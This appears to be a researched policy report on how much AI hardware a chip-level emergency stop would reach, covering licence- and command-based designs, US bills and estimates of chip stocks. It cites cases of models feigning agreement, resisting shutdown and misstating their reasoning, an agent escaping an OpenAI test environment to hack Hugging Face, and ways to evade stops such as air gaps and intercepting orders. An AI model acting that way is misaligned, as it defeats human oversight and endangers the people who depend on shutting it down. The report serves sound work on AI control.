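# How much AI hardware a chip-level emergency stop would reach: existing chips, consumer graphics cards and non-US accelerators

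## What a chip-level emergency stop is and why its reach matters

A chip-level emergency stop, also called an off-switch or kill switch, is a proposed feature of AI chips that would let an authorized party, such as a government agency, disable them remotely. It is usually meant for an emergency in which an AI system has escaped human control and its developer can no longer shut it down by ordinary means. A law requiring the feature would apply to new chips first, because nobody can rebuild the circuits of a chip already sold. Older chips would keep running in data centers, offices and homes. A stop could therefore work on every chip that has it and still leave much of the world's AI computing power unaffected. The size of that share depends on how many chips are already in use, how fast their owners replace them and which hardware the law leaves out.

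### Accelerators and rogue AI

A large language model consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. To produce each fragment of text, which is often shorter than a word, a computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight in use. With 100 billion weights in use, that is about 200 billion operations. A general-purpose processor does this slowly because it has at most a few hundred cores, designed for long sequences of varied instructions. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is built for the arithmetic of AI models. It performs thousands of multiplications at once and holds the weights in fast memory close by. The best-known accelerators are the data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) of the American company Nvidia, whose design grew out of chips for drawing video-game images. Google makes its own accelerator, the TPU, and the Chinese company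 Huawei makes the Ascend.

Developers need these chips to train and run their models, so controlling the chips also gives governments a way to intervene. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, gives three reasons that recur in the literature: large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them; a government can deny a buyer advanced chips; and the number of arithmetic operations is a measurable but rough proxy for what an AI system can do. A trained model has none of these properties to the same degree. It is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it.

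A rogue AI is an AI system that keeps acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it and resists being shut down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which leading models feigned agreement with their developers' aims, tried to avoid shutdown or misrepresented their own reasoning. These actions fall well short of an escape, but Ma and colleagues, who are engineers at Princeton University, give them as the reason for doubting safeguards that rely on a model's cooperation. A rogue AI would still need accelerators. It might copy its weights to rented or stolen machines, but each copy could work only as fast as its hardware allowed. With less hardware, the engineers argue, the system must either take longer to do the same work or use a weaker model.

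### Why some people want a stop in the chip

Developers can already control AI models through software by training them to behave, filtering their inputs and outputs, and restricting the files and tools they can use. Legislators have proposed adding an emergency stop at the same level. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a US bill under which the Department of Homeland Security could order the throttling or shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train. Such an order works as long as the developer controls the machines running the model, but it does little about a copy of the weights on someone else's machines.

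Ma and colleagues describe another problem that arises even on the developer's own machines. An AI agent is useful only if people give it wide access to the computer it works on, but the safeguards usually run in the same layers of software on that computer. They compare such an agent to a corporate insider because it can misuse whatever permissions its job requires and may be able to rewrite the rules meant to constrain it. They propose moving enforcement below any layer that software can reach.

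A simpler way to stop a chip is to cut its power. The 2025 catalogue *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists unplugging a data center from both its main and backup supplies, or unplugging only particular servers so that unrelated work in the same building can continue. At a known site with a willing operator, a switch in the chip would seem to add little beyond speed and precision. The case for one rests on other sites, because a stop inside the chip would go wherever the chip went. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, grants that physical control of data centers is the most straightforward method, but argues that commercial and strategic pressures put powerful chips in places with little oversight, where thieves or unauthorized users may get hold of them.

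A full shutdown would also disable a chip for every user and every task, and Ma and colleagues regard it as fit only for threats that are certain and severe. They instead propose a brake, made of circuits that reduce a chip's access to its own memory while it runs. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older data-center GPU, cutting one memory resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 percent. In an estimate of reach, a brake of that strength counts as a partial stop, because the chip would keep at least a fifth of its performance.

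### Command-based and licence-based stops

The proposals fall into two families, which differ in what a chip does when it receives no message at all.

With a command-based stop, the chip runs until it receives an order to halt. The authority attaches a digital signature to the order, a code that only the holder of a secret "private" key can produce, and sends it to the chip over a network. The chip checks the signature against a matching "public" key stored inside it and halts only if the signature is valid. Ma and colleagues describe a trigger of this sort for their brake and expect the signature check to take up most of the delay, because the switch itself acts within a single clock cycle. They also note that an AI system or a hostile person may intercept the order before it reaches the chip, which would then keep running.

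With a licence-based stop, a chip halts or slows unless it regularly receives a signed licence. Each licence lets the chip run for a limited time or a limited number of operations. Before the licence runs out, the chip requests a new one from the authority, directly or through its owner, and checks the signature on the reply. The authority stops the chip by not issuing a new licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 proposal for secure AI hardware, calls this the only reliable form of remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block any order to stop. If the owner blocks the messages of a licence-based system, the chip halts or slows when its current licence runs out.

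Designers have suggested several places for the licence check. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a small separate processor on the chip that needs ongoing signed certification from an outside party. Others would put the check in firmware, the maker-signed low-level software that starts and runs a chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls its version offline licensing and likens it to a pause button.

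This reliability makes a licence-based stop slower and makes users more dependent on the authority. A chip with a fresh one-week licence can run for up to a week after the authority decides to stop it, which is a long time in a fast-moving emergency. Shorter licences reduce that delay but make every legitimate user more vulnerable to a broken connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore contact by satellite link or even by carrying storage devices to the site. A command-based stop could act within seconds on every chip it reached, and it would need no traffic in normal times. It suits chips whose owners cooperate, while a licence-based stop is better for chips whose owners are hostile or unknown.

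Command-based and licence-based systems also fail differently if someone steals the authority's private key. In a command-based system, the thief could shut down other people's chips. In a licence-based system, the thief could keep chips running that the authority wanted to stop, which defeats the system's purpose but causes no outage. To cause an outage in a licence-based system, an attacker would have to destroy the key or cut off the supply of licences.

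### A purpose-built design: the embedded off-switch

Petrie's embedded off-switch is the most detailed licence-based design for new chips. It would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the circuits that do the computing. Most security features instead sit in one place on a chip, so an attacker has to defeat only that one feature. Each security block works independently and performs some simple but necessary operation, such as one part of the addition logic or a switch that sends data left or right. If a block lacks permission, it stops performing its operation and the chip produces faulty results.

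The cycle begins when a block generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to the authority. For each nonce, the authority signs and returns a licence valid only for that nonce. The block verifies the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance, a counter that falls by one with each operation the block permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

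Because the counter measures operations rather than hours, a busy chip exhausts its permission sooner than an idle one, so in an emergency the chips in a fleet would halt at different times. A chip that loses power, even briefly, cannot resume until the authority approves it again.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing a licence. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new one matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. The public key is wired into the block, so nobody can alter it after manufacture, and the chip holds no secret for an attacker to extract. Petrie estimates that each block needs roughly 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

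The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with about a billion dollars and expert staff that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. Such a group could try to make a block skip its check by disturbing the voltage or firing a laser at it, or edit the circuits with a focused ion beam. Either method might work on one block, but the attacker would have to repeat it on most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the logic next to them. Defending against a hostile state is harder, and Petrie treats it as an ambition. A state might have people inside the factory that makes the chips, or know of weaknesses in the cryptography that others have missed. Petrie leaves open who should decide on licences, but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement. Several parties might have to approve each licence jointly, which would also make the keys harder to steal.

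All of this is still only a design. Ansari considers Petrie's blocks technically plausible but in need of more research, and reports that on-chip mechanisms of this kind have no working prototypes. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had them.

### What today's chips contain

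Nvidia has denied that its chips have any such feature and has argued that they never should. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported this position in early August, when some policymakers were discussing remote controls on exported chips. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. The company cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers soon found basic flaws in it. Nvidia also noted that its GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars.

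The objection is a strong one against any stop that depends on one key. Thousands of security blocks do not answer it, because they would all trust the same authority. Joint approval and separate keys for different batches of chips, which Petrie suggests, would limit the damage from a theft or an error but not eliminate it.

Nvidia has since repeated its denial more precisely. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* quotes a statement, credited to Reuters, that no feature in Nvidia's GPUs allows the company or a remote actor to disable them. Nvidia has an interest in reassuring customers, but an authority cannot plan an emergency response around a switch whose maker denies that it exists, so coverage of Nvidia's chips starts at zero.

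Nvidia offers software that monitors chips remotely. In late 2025 it announced a monitoring service for data centers, which it described as optional, read-only and unable to change how a GPU operates. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require a tool called Fleet Intelligence for non-US "neoclouds", companies that mostly rent out GPUs to AI developers. The tool verifies the identity and location of chips and covers more than 100,000 of them. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that the tool had been largely optional until then. Knowing where a chip is would help an authority send someone to unplug it, but it isn't itself a way to stop the chip.

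Nvidia's denial applies only to its own chips. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own accelerators and control their own firmware, so the denial doesn't show whether those chips contain a remote stop. Until their makers document a working one, a cautious estimate would assume that an emergency stop would not reach these chips.

### Measuring reach

Accelerators differ too much in computing power to measure a stock of them by counting chips. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by peak operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work. Nvidia's specifications give about 1,979 trillion such operations per second for the standard data-center version of the H100 and 624 trillion for the older A100, so an A100 is worth about 0.32 H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory or the links between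 chips. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same peak speed as the H100 and counts as 1 H100e, although its larger and faster memory lets it run big models more quickly.

Coverage is the share of all usable AI compute, in H100e, that sits on chips with a working stop. Residual compute is the amount that would keep running after the authority used the stop, or the total multiplied by one minus the coverage. Both can rise at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world has 20 million H100e and a stop covers half, so 10 million keep running. If the total later grows to 100 million and coverage rises to 80 percent, 20 million keep running, and a rogue AI has twice as much compute left to use despite the higher coverage. An estimate of reach therefore has to include both the share of the world's AI compute that would stop and the amount that would keep running.

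## Deciding which chips count as covered

Estimating the reach of an emergency stop starts with sorting chips into those it would halt and those it would not. A chip counts as covered only if it has a working stop, the stop is switched on, the authority can trigger it, and it takes effect soon enough to matter. A chip that fails any of these conditions would keep running, so its computing power belongs to the residual.

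### What a chip needs in order to count

A chip counts as covered only if the stop feature is already in its circuits or firmware. Unbuilt designs, laws that have not yet taken effect, and software that only reports a chip's location or temperature do not count.

A feature can also be available without being in use. One example is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, which can locate chips but not stop them. It covers roughly 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the millions Nvidia has sold, and Nvidia gave no start date for its new requirement that overseas neoclouds run it, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). If the tool could stop chips, an estimate of its reach should count only the chips running it on the day of the emergency.

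Whether a chip counts as covered also depends on who can change the setting. If the owner can turn a stop off, the chip counts in an emergency where the owner wants the authority's help, but not where the owner is hostile or a rogue AI has taken over the owner's administrator account. A coverage figure therefore means little without a stated assumption about the owner.

The authority must also be able to trigger the stop. A command-based stop requires a working connection to the chip when the order is given, while a licence-based stop requires that the chip has no large reserve of unused allowance. In Petrie's design, each licence adds to a chip's allowance, so if the authority granted licences faster than chips used them up, owners could build up a stock that could last for months.

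How fast a stop must work depends on the emergency. A stop that takes a week may be quick enough against a group slowly training a model on stolen chips, but too slow against an AI system that is breaking into more computers every hour. An estimate of coverage should therefore count the chips that could be stopped within a stated deadline, such as one day or one month.

Each condition applies only to the compute that met the previous one, so the shares multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 percent of the world's AI compute is on chips with the feature, that the feature is switched on for 90 percent of that compute, and that within a day the authority can stop 90 percent of the compute where it is switched on. Coverage for a one-day deadline is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65 percent, so more than a third of the compute keeps running even though each share is high.

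### A data center cut off from the internet

Some operators keep a data center off the internet to protect secrets, which is called an air gap. Others could disconnect theirs in minutes by pulling a cable, and a hostile owner would have reason to do so on hearing that a shutdown was coming.

Suppose such a site holds 1,000 H100s with a command-based stop, and the authority orders a shutdown. The order never arrives, so the chips keep running until someone enters the building or cuts its power. All 1,000 therefore count as uncovered.

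Now suppose the chips have a licence-based stop with one-week licences. Because the site is offline, its staff carry the chips' requests out on a storage device and bring the signed licences back. To stop the chips, the authority refuses the next batch of requests. A chip whose licence began that morning can run for almost another week, while one whose licence began six days earlier will stop within a day. If the starting dates are spread evenly over the week, about a seventh of the chips stop in the first 24 hours, half within three and a half days and all within seven days. In general, if the starting dates are spread evenly and each licence lasts for time L, the share of chips stopped after time t is t/L, until all have stopped at time L.

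| Length of licence | Stopped after 6 hours | Stopped after 1 day | Stopped after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 week | 4% | 14% | 100% |
| 30 days | 1% | 3% | 23% |

Renewing licences early makes the delay longer. If staff renew each licence when half its term is left, every chip always has between three and a half and seven days remaining, so none stops before Thursday night. Cautious operators would probably renew early, since a late courier would otherwise shut down their site.

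The chips can also keep computing until their licences run out. If licence expiry dates are evenly spread, the average chip has three and a half days left, which gives the site 3,500 chip-days of computing after the authority's decision. A licence that counts operations, as Petrie's does, limits this computing directly, because a chip running at half speed lasts twice as long but computes no more in total. A licence that counts days needs a clock inside the chip that the owner cannot set back.

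With a one-day deadline, the site therefore adds about 143 H100e to the covered total under one-week licences and nothing under a command-based stop. If the licence controlled a brake that reduced a chip's performance by 80 percent, the site would add about 114 H100e. Officials who could reach the building and cut its power by Monday evening would shut down more computing power than either kind of stop. The licence is more useful at a site they cannot find or enter.

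### The Chip Security Act

None of this is close to becoming law in the United States. The Chip Security Act, the bill that has advanced furthest toward regulating what AI chips must do, is meant to find smuggled chips. Republican Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*).

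The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a forbidden destination.

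Despite its name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers among the options. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a revised version of the act as an amendment to the annual defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let a US company with chips abroad comply by regularly certifying that it still controls all of them, without adding any new feature to the chips.

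The most technical option is a ping, in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond means the chip is within 100 kilometers. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gives the accuracy as about 50 miles. Voltgrid News cites an estimate of 20 miles at best from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Either would usually be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China.

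Under the June text, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a lock that disables a chip outside a permitted area). The Act therefore can't be read as an order to mandate a stop, but the clause would not prevent a manufacturer from adding one or Congress from requiring one in another law. That makes it narrower than a prohibition, which is how the Action Fund describes the same wording in an earlier version. Under another clause, the department does not have to mandate location checks that need changes to hardware.

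The bill's term "covered integrated circuit products" can mislead here because it refers to the chips that the bill regulates, all of which could comply fully without having an emergency stop. The bill therefore creates no coverage for an emergency shutdown.

Its scope still matters because a later law on emergency stops might copy it. The June text excludes all chips inside the United States. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, finds that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up there. If that split continued, a stop with the same scope could reach at most 28 percent of AI compute, even after owners had replaced every older chip. Excluding domestic chips makes sense for a law against smuggling chips out of the country, but much less sense for a law against rogue AI, because several of the companies most likely to build such a system train their models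 in the United States.

High-end consumer graphics cards also fall outside the June text, which applies only to products designed or marketed for data centers. A gaming card would seem to stay exempt even if its buyer put it in a server. The Commerce Department could vary the mechanism by region and company, or waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened US competitiveness.

The bill would reach some chips that are already abroad. It covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip exported years earlier could come under the rules when its owner sold it. Such a chip could meet the rules through a software check, but it could not be fitted with a stop that needed new circuits.

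The deadlines are long. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027. The department would then have until December 2028 to assess "enhanced" mechanisms, and up to two more years to require any it considered appropriate. Rehman, a worried reader of the bill with no legal training, calculates a worst case of about four years and notes that the May 2025 version had shorter deadlines. The enhanced stage is also optional, since the department "may" impose it. The June version weakens the basic stage too. The committee's text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while Huizenga's amendment ties it to what the department has recommended in an earlier report to Congress.

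The bill's prospects improved sharply in late 2026. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described growing support in Congress for limits on chip exports after allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed and that lawmakers expected to release the full package within days.

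That makes enactment likely, though the final wording could differ from the March and June versions. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, was more cautious in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). He put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass at up to 65 percent.

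### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, mentioned earlier, does require an off-switch, but places the duty on the developers of AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a powerful model slowed or shut down after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

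Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that a company without the required switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the rules apply to.

The bill came days after an AI agent broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and the agent combined one of its GPT models with an unreleased OpenAI model. Roll Call gives the incident as the background to the bill. Lieu's statement warned more generally of powerful systems that go rogue or resist human intervention.

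A developer's switch suits cases where the agent attacks outside computers while its weights stay on machines the developer controls. The developer can end the program, which stops the agent wherever it was working. No chip needs a special feature, so the Act could take effect much sooner than a hardware mandate. It would also apply inside the United States, where the Chip Security Act would not. But if a copy of the weights were running on someone else's chips, fines of $20 million a day would not help, because the developer might be willing to comply but unable to. The Act therefore adds no covered chips, though it would make them less likely to be needed in some emergencies.

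### Nvidia's objection and the supporters' reply

Nvidia argues that whoever gained control of a built-in switch could disable a vast number of chips at once. It compares the idea to buying a car from a dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Some people cite the "find my phone" and "remote wipe" functions of smartphones as models for a GPU kill switch. Nvidia rejects the comparison, saying that those are optional software features under the user's control, not hardware backdoors. The software it supports for its own GPUs handles tasks such as diagnostics, performance monitoring and patching, with the user's knowledge and consent.

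The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act would require nothing that Nvidia fears. It says location software could not change a chip's performance or turn it off, so a chip smuggled to another country would keep working as before. The owner would control the software, and companies would hold the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group, like Nvidia, opposes kill switches.

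This is a good defense of the bill, and Nvidia's decision to require location checks from some of its own customers suggests the company finds them acceptable. But the defense doesn't support an emergency stop, because it depends on the promise that nobody will be able to switch anything off. Legislators who voted for the Act on that understanding might resist a later proposal to add a stop through the same software.

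Nvidia's distinction between user-controlled software and built-in switches also conflicts with the need for a stop that works against hostile owners, and better engineering would not resolve this. A software stop that the user can turn off would not be a hardware backdoor in Nvidia's sense, but a hostile owner could disable it. Nvidia objects to stops that the user cannot turn off, which are the kind that would work against such an owner. If Nvidia's view prevails, an authority can expect at most an optional stop. Data-center operators might buy one to protect themselves against their own AI systems, and those chips would count as covered in emergencies where the operator cooperated and kept control of the settings. Coverage against hostile owners would remain zero for Nvidia's future chips, as it is for its present ones.

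If the Act's supporters prevail, coverage also stays at zero, but the June text would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every regulated chip abroad. In an emergency, officials could use that record to decide which buildings to contact or disconnect. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because inspectors could also use it to check compliance with a future AI treaty.

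The Act's history also suggests that a mandate for an emergency stop would move slowly. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The Action Fund adds that prototypes already work on H100s. Even so, the bill's first deadline would come more than two and a half years after its introduction, for a check that needs only software or an audit. An emergency stop would face stronger opposition, and the estimate Ansari cites allows 18 months to four years just to develop the hardware. Chips sold in the meantime would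 be legacy chips.

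## Counting the AI chips already in use

If a mandate for emergency stops took effect today, the chips that predate it would probably total more than 40 million H100 equivalents (H100e). No government or company publishes such a total. The best public estimates come from the databases listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and Epoch last updated the one on chip sales on November 24, 2026. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them in that year.

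The figure of 40 million is a projection. Chipmakers had sold about 16 million H100e through September 2025, and Epoch AI found in November 2026 that total 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Multiplying the two gives about 42 million H100e for September 2026, and chipmakers have sold more since. The true figure could easily differ by several million.

### How the estimates work

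Chip makers rarely say how many AI chips they sell, but they do report revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes each quarter's revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, had brought in about $126 billion by October 2025. At an average price of $30,000, that is 4.2 million chips.

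Epoch compares its results with figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million of the newer Blackwells outside China through October 2025. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the 6 million are 3 million chips. Epoch's full model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The close match on Hoppers is weaker evidence for the model because Epoch had already adjusted its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in light of Huang's figures. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so if Huang's figures are exact, the model was short by about 0.9 million H100e overall, around 5 percent of the world total at the time. The gap would be smaller if many of the missing chips were the cheaper, less powerful versions of Blackwell.

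Counting Google's TPUs takes more steps because Google has mostly kept them for its own data centers. Epoch starts with the revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. It subtracts revenue from networking equipment and other customers, which leaves about $12 billion from Google in 2025. It then estimates the price of a chip from its production cost. A TPU v7 costs Broadcom roughly $5,000, and a profit margin of about 60 percent implies that Google pays around $12,000.

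The worst known error was Epoch's January 2026 estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times the actual number. Each Trainium2 counts as only about two-thirds of an H100e, so the error came to about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4 percent of the world total.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent ranges for most individual estimates, and the top of a typical range is about twice the bottom. An error that large for one maker barely changes the total, so the total is more reliable than the individual estimates. Nvidia's figures matter most, because a wrong assumption about its prices would shift the whole count, but they are also the firmest.

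### Sold chips and running chips

Chips may take weeks or months to install after delivery. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. This supports the higher figure, but Nvidia often records a sale when a server assembler receives the chips, before the cloud company has them, so the delay between sale and use can be longer than the installation time.

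An estimate of reach needs to count both the running chips and the legacy stock. The running chips determine the residual compute, because a rogue AI could use only those on the day of an emergency. The legacy stock is larger because it also includes chips still in their crates, which lack a stop too and will probably be running within months.

Epoch AI's count leaves out accelerators made by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and startups such as Cerebras. Epoch judges that together these provide less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older versions, each with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. The count also excludes gaming graphics cards, chips sold before 2022 and Nvidia's unsold inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

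Epoch does not subtract chips that owners have retired, which has inflated its total only slightly so far. Even if every A100 sold since 2022 had been scrapped, the total would fall by less than 300,000 H100e, under 2 percent of the stock in late 2025.

### Shares by maker

Epoch AI has published sales estimates for each chip model and quarter. The table adds them up through the end of September 2025, when the last complete quarter in that series ended, with Amazon's figures lowered to fit the company's own disclosure.

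| Designer | Chips sold (millions) | H100e (millions) | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.2 | 10.7 | 67% |
| Google | 5.4 | 2.8 | 18% |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Amazon | 2.1 | 0.9 | 6% |
| Huawei | 1.1 | 0.6 | 4% |
| Total | 18.5 | 16.0 | 100% |

Epoch's shares for the end of 2025 are close to these, at about 65 percent for Nvidia and 18 percent for Google.

A mandate that bound only Nvidia would therefore miss about a third of the computing power, even after owners had replaced every Nvidia chip with a new one. If the makers that Epoch doesn't track held another 10 percent of the stock, the mandate would miss about 40 percent. Nvidia accounts for only half of the chips by number, because many of Google's and Amazon's chips are less powerful.

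Adding Google would raise the ceiling to about 84 percent, and adding AMD and Amazon as well would raise it to about 96 percent. All four companies are American, so a single US law could bind the designers of nearly all the AI computing power in the table. The Chip Security Act applies when a company exports or transfers a chip, but Google and Amazon have kept almost all their accelerators and rented out time on them. To reach most of those chips, a law would have to cover chips that a company orders for its own use, not only exports and sales to outside customers.

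Google's practice is changing, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own directly, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.5 times as much as a year earlier. Worldwide sales of AI computing power have grown at about the same yearly rate since 2024, so Google's share of new chips has probably stayed near a fifth.

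### Shares by owner

The largest fleets belong to five companies known as hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world's total, or the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips, and Meta held the equivalent of 2.3 million.

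Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales among customers by starting from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. It then uses analysts' estimates to split that half among them and checks the result against what each customer spent on buildings and equipment. Each customer's share is less certain than the combined figure, especially Oracle's before 2025.

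This concentration would make an emergency response easier to organize, because officials could reach 71 percent of the stock by contacting five companies. Each company can cut the power to its own machines or install new firmware on them.

The other 29 percent came to about 5.8 million H100e. CoreWeave held roughly 0.85 million, xAI, the AI developer now owned by SpaceX, about 0.55 million, and recorded Chinese customers about 1.1 million. That leaves some 3.3 million H100e, a sixth of the world's stock, spread among dozens of smaller neoclouds, government-backed projects outside the United States and other buyers. Nobody has published a full list of these owners. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e for all its research, training and services, so these chips could support an operation nearly twice that size if someone managed to combine them.

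The company that uses an AI chip often doesn't own it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the database counts those chips under the cloud companies that own them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the running compute at the end of 2025. If the AI labs inside Google and Meta are included, the share was probably still below half.

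A duty placed only on those five developers would therefore not cover more than half of the running compute. A duty on owners would cover much more, including the machines that developers rent, because the cloud company controls the building and the power. But a general shutdown of the hyperscalers' fleets would also stop a lot of work unrelated to advanced AI models. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses much of its own to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

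### Shares by country

Ownership records do not show where a chip is. An American company may put its chips in Ireland or Malaysia, and a Chinese company may rent chips in either place. Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips are. The 72 percent share for the United States given earlier comes from this estimate. China has about 10 percent, which leaves 18 percent for the rest of the world.

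US authorities could therefore send people to the sites that hold nearly three-quarters of the stock, regardless of who made or owned the chips. For the rest, they would need cooperation from foreign governments or the chips' owners, or a stop that worked remotely.

The 10 percent figure for China is almost double the share calculated from ownership data. Epoch AI attributes to Chinese customers about 400,000 H100e of officially sold Nvidia chips and all of Huawei's output, which was about 710,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025. Together these make 1.1 million H100e, just over 5 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide.

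Smuggled chips can account for the difference. Epoch estimates them separately, at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025. Adding them raises China's share to between 7 and 14 percent, a range that includes the customs figure. The world total stays the same, because Nvidia had already counted those chips as sales to someone else. Customs data can include some smuggled chips because the importing country may record a shipment that the exporting country does not. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

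The match is only approximate because the ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, while Epoch published the customs estimate in October 2026. Data on China are also generally sparse. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's separate data on individual computing clusters and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because the data cover only verified systems.

For an emergency stop, 10 percent is the more useful figure, because a chip's location determines which government can enter the building it is in. The figure also suggests that American-designed chips provide most of the AI compute in China, since 10 percent of 20 million H100e is 2 million and Huawei made only about a third of that. A mandate on American designers could in principle build a stop into future chips that reached China, including smuggled ones, though the stop would have to be licence-based to work against hostile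 owners.

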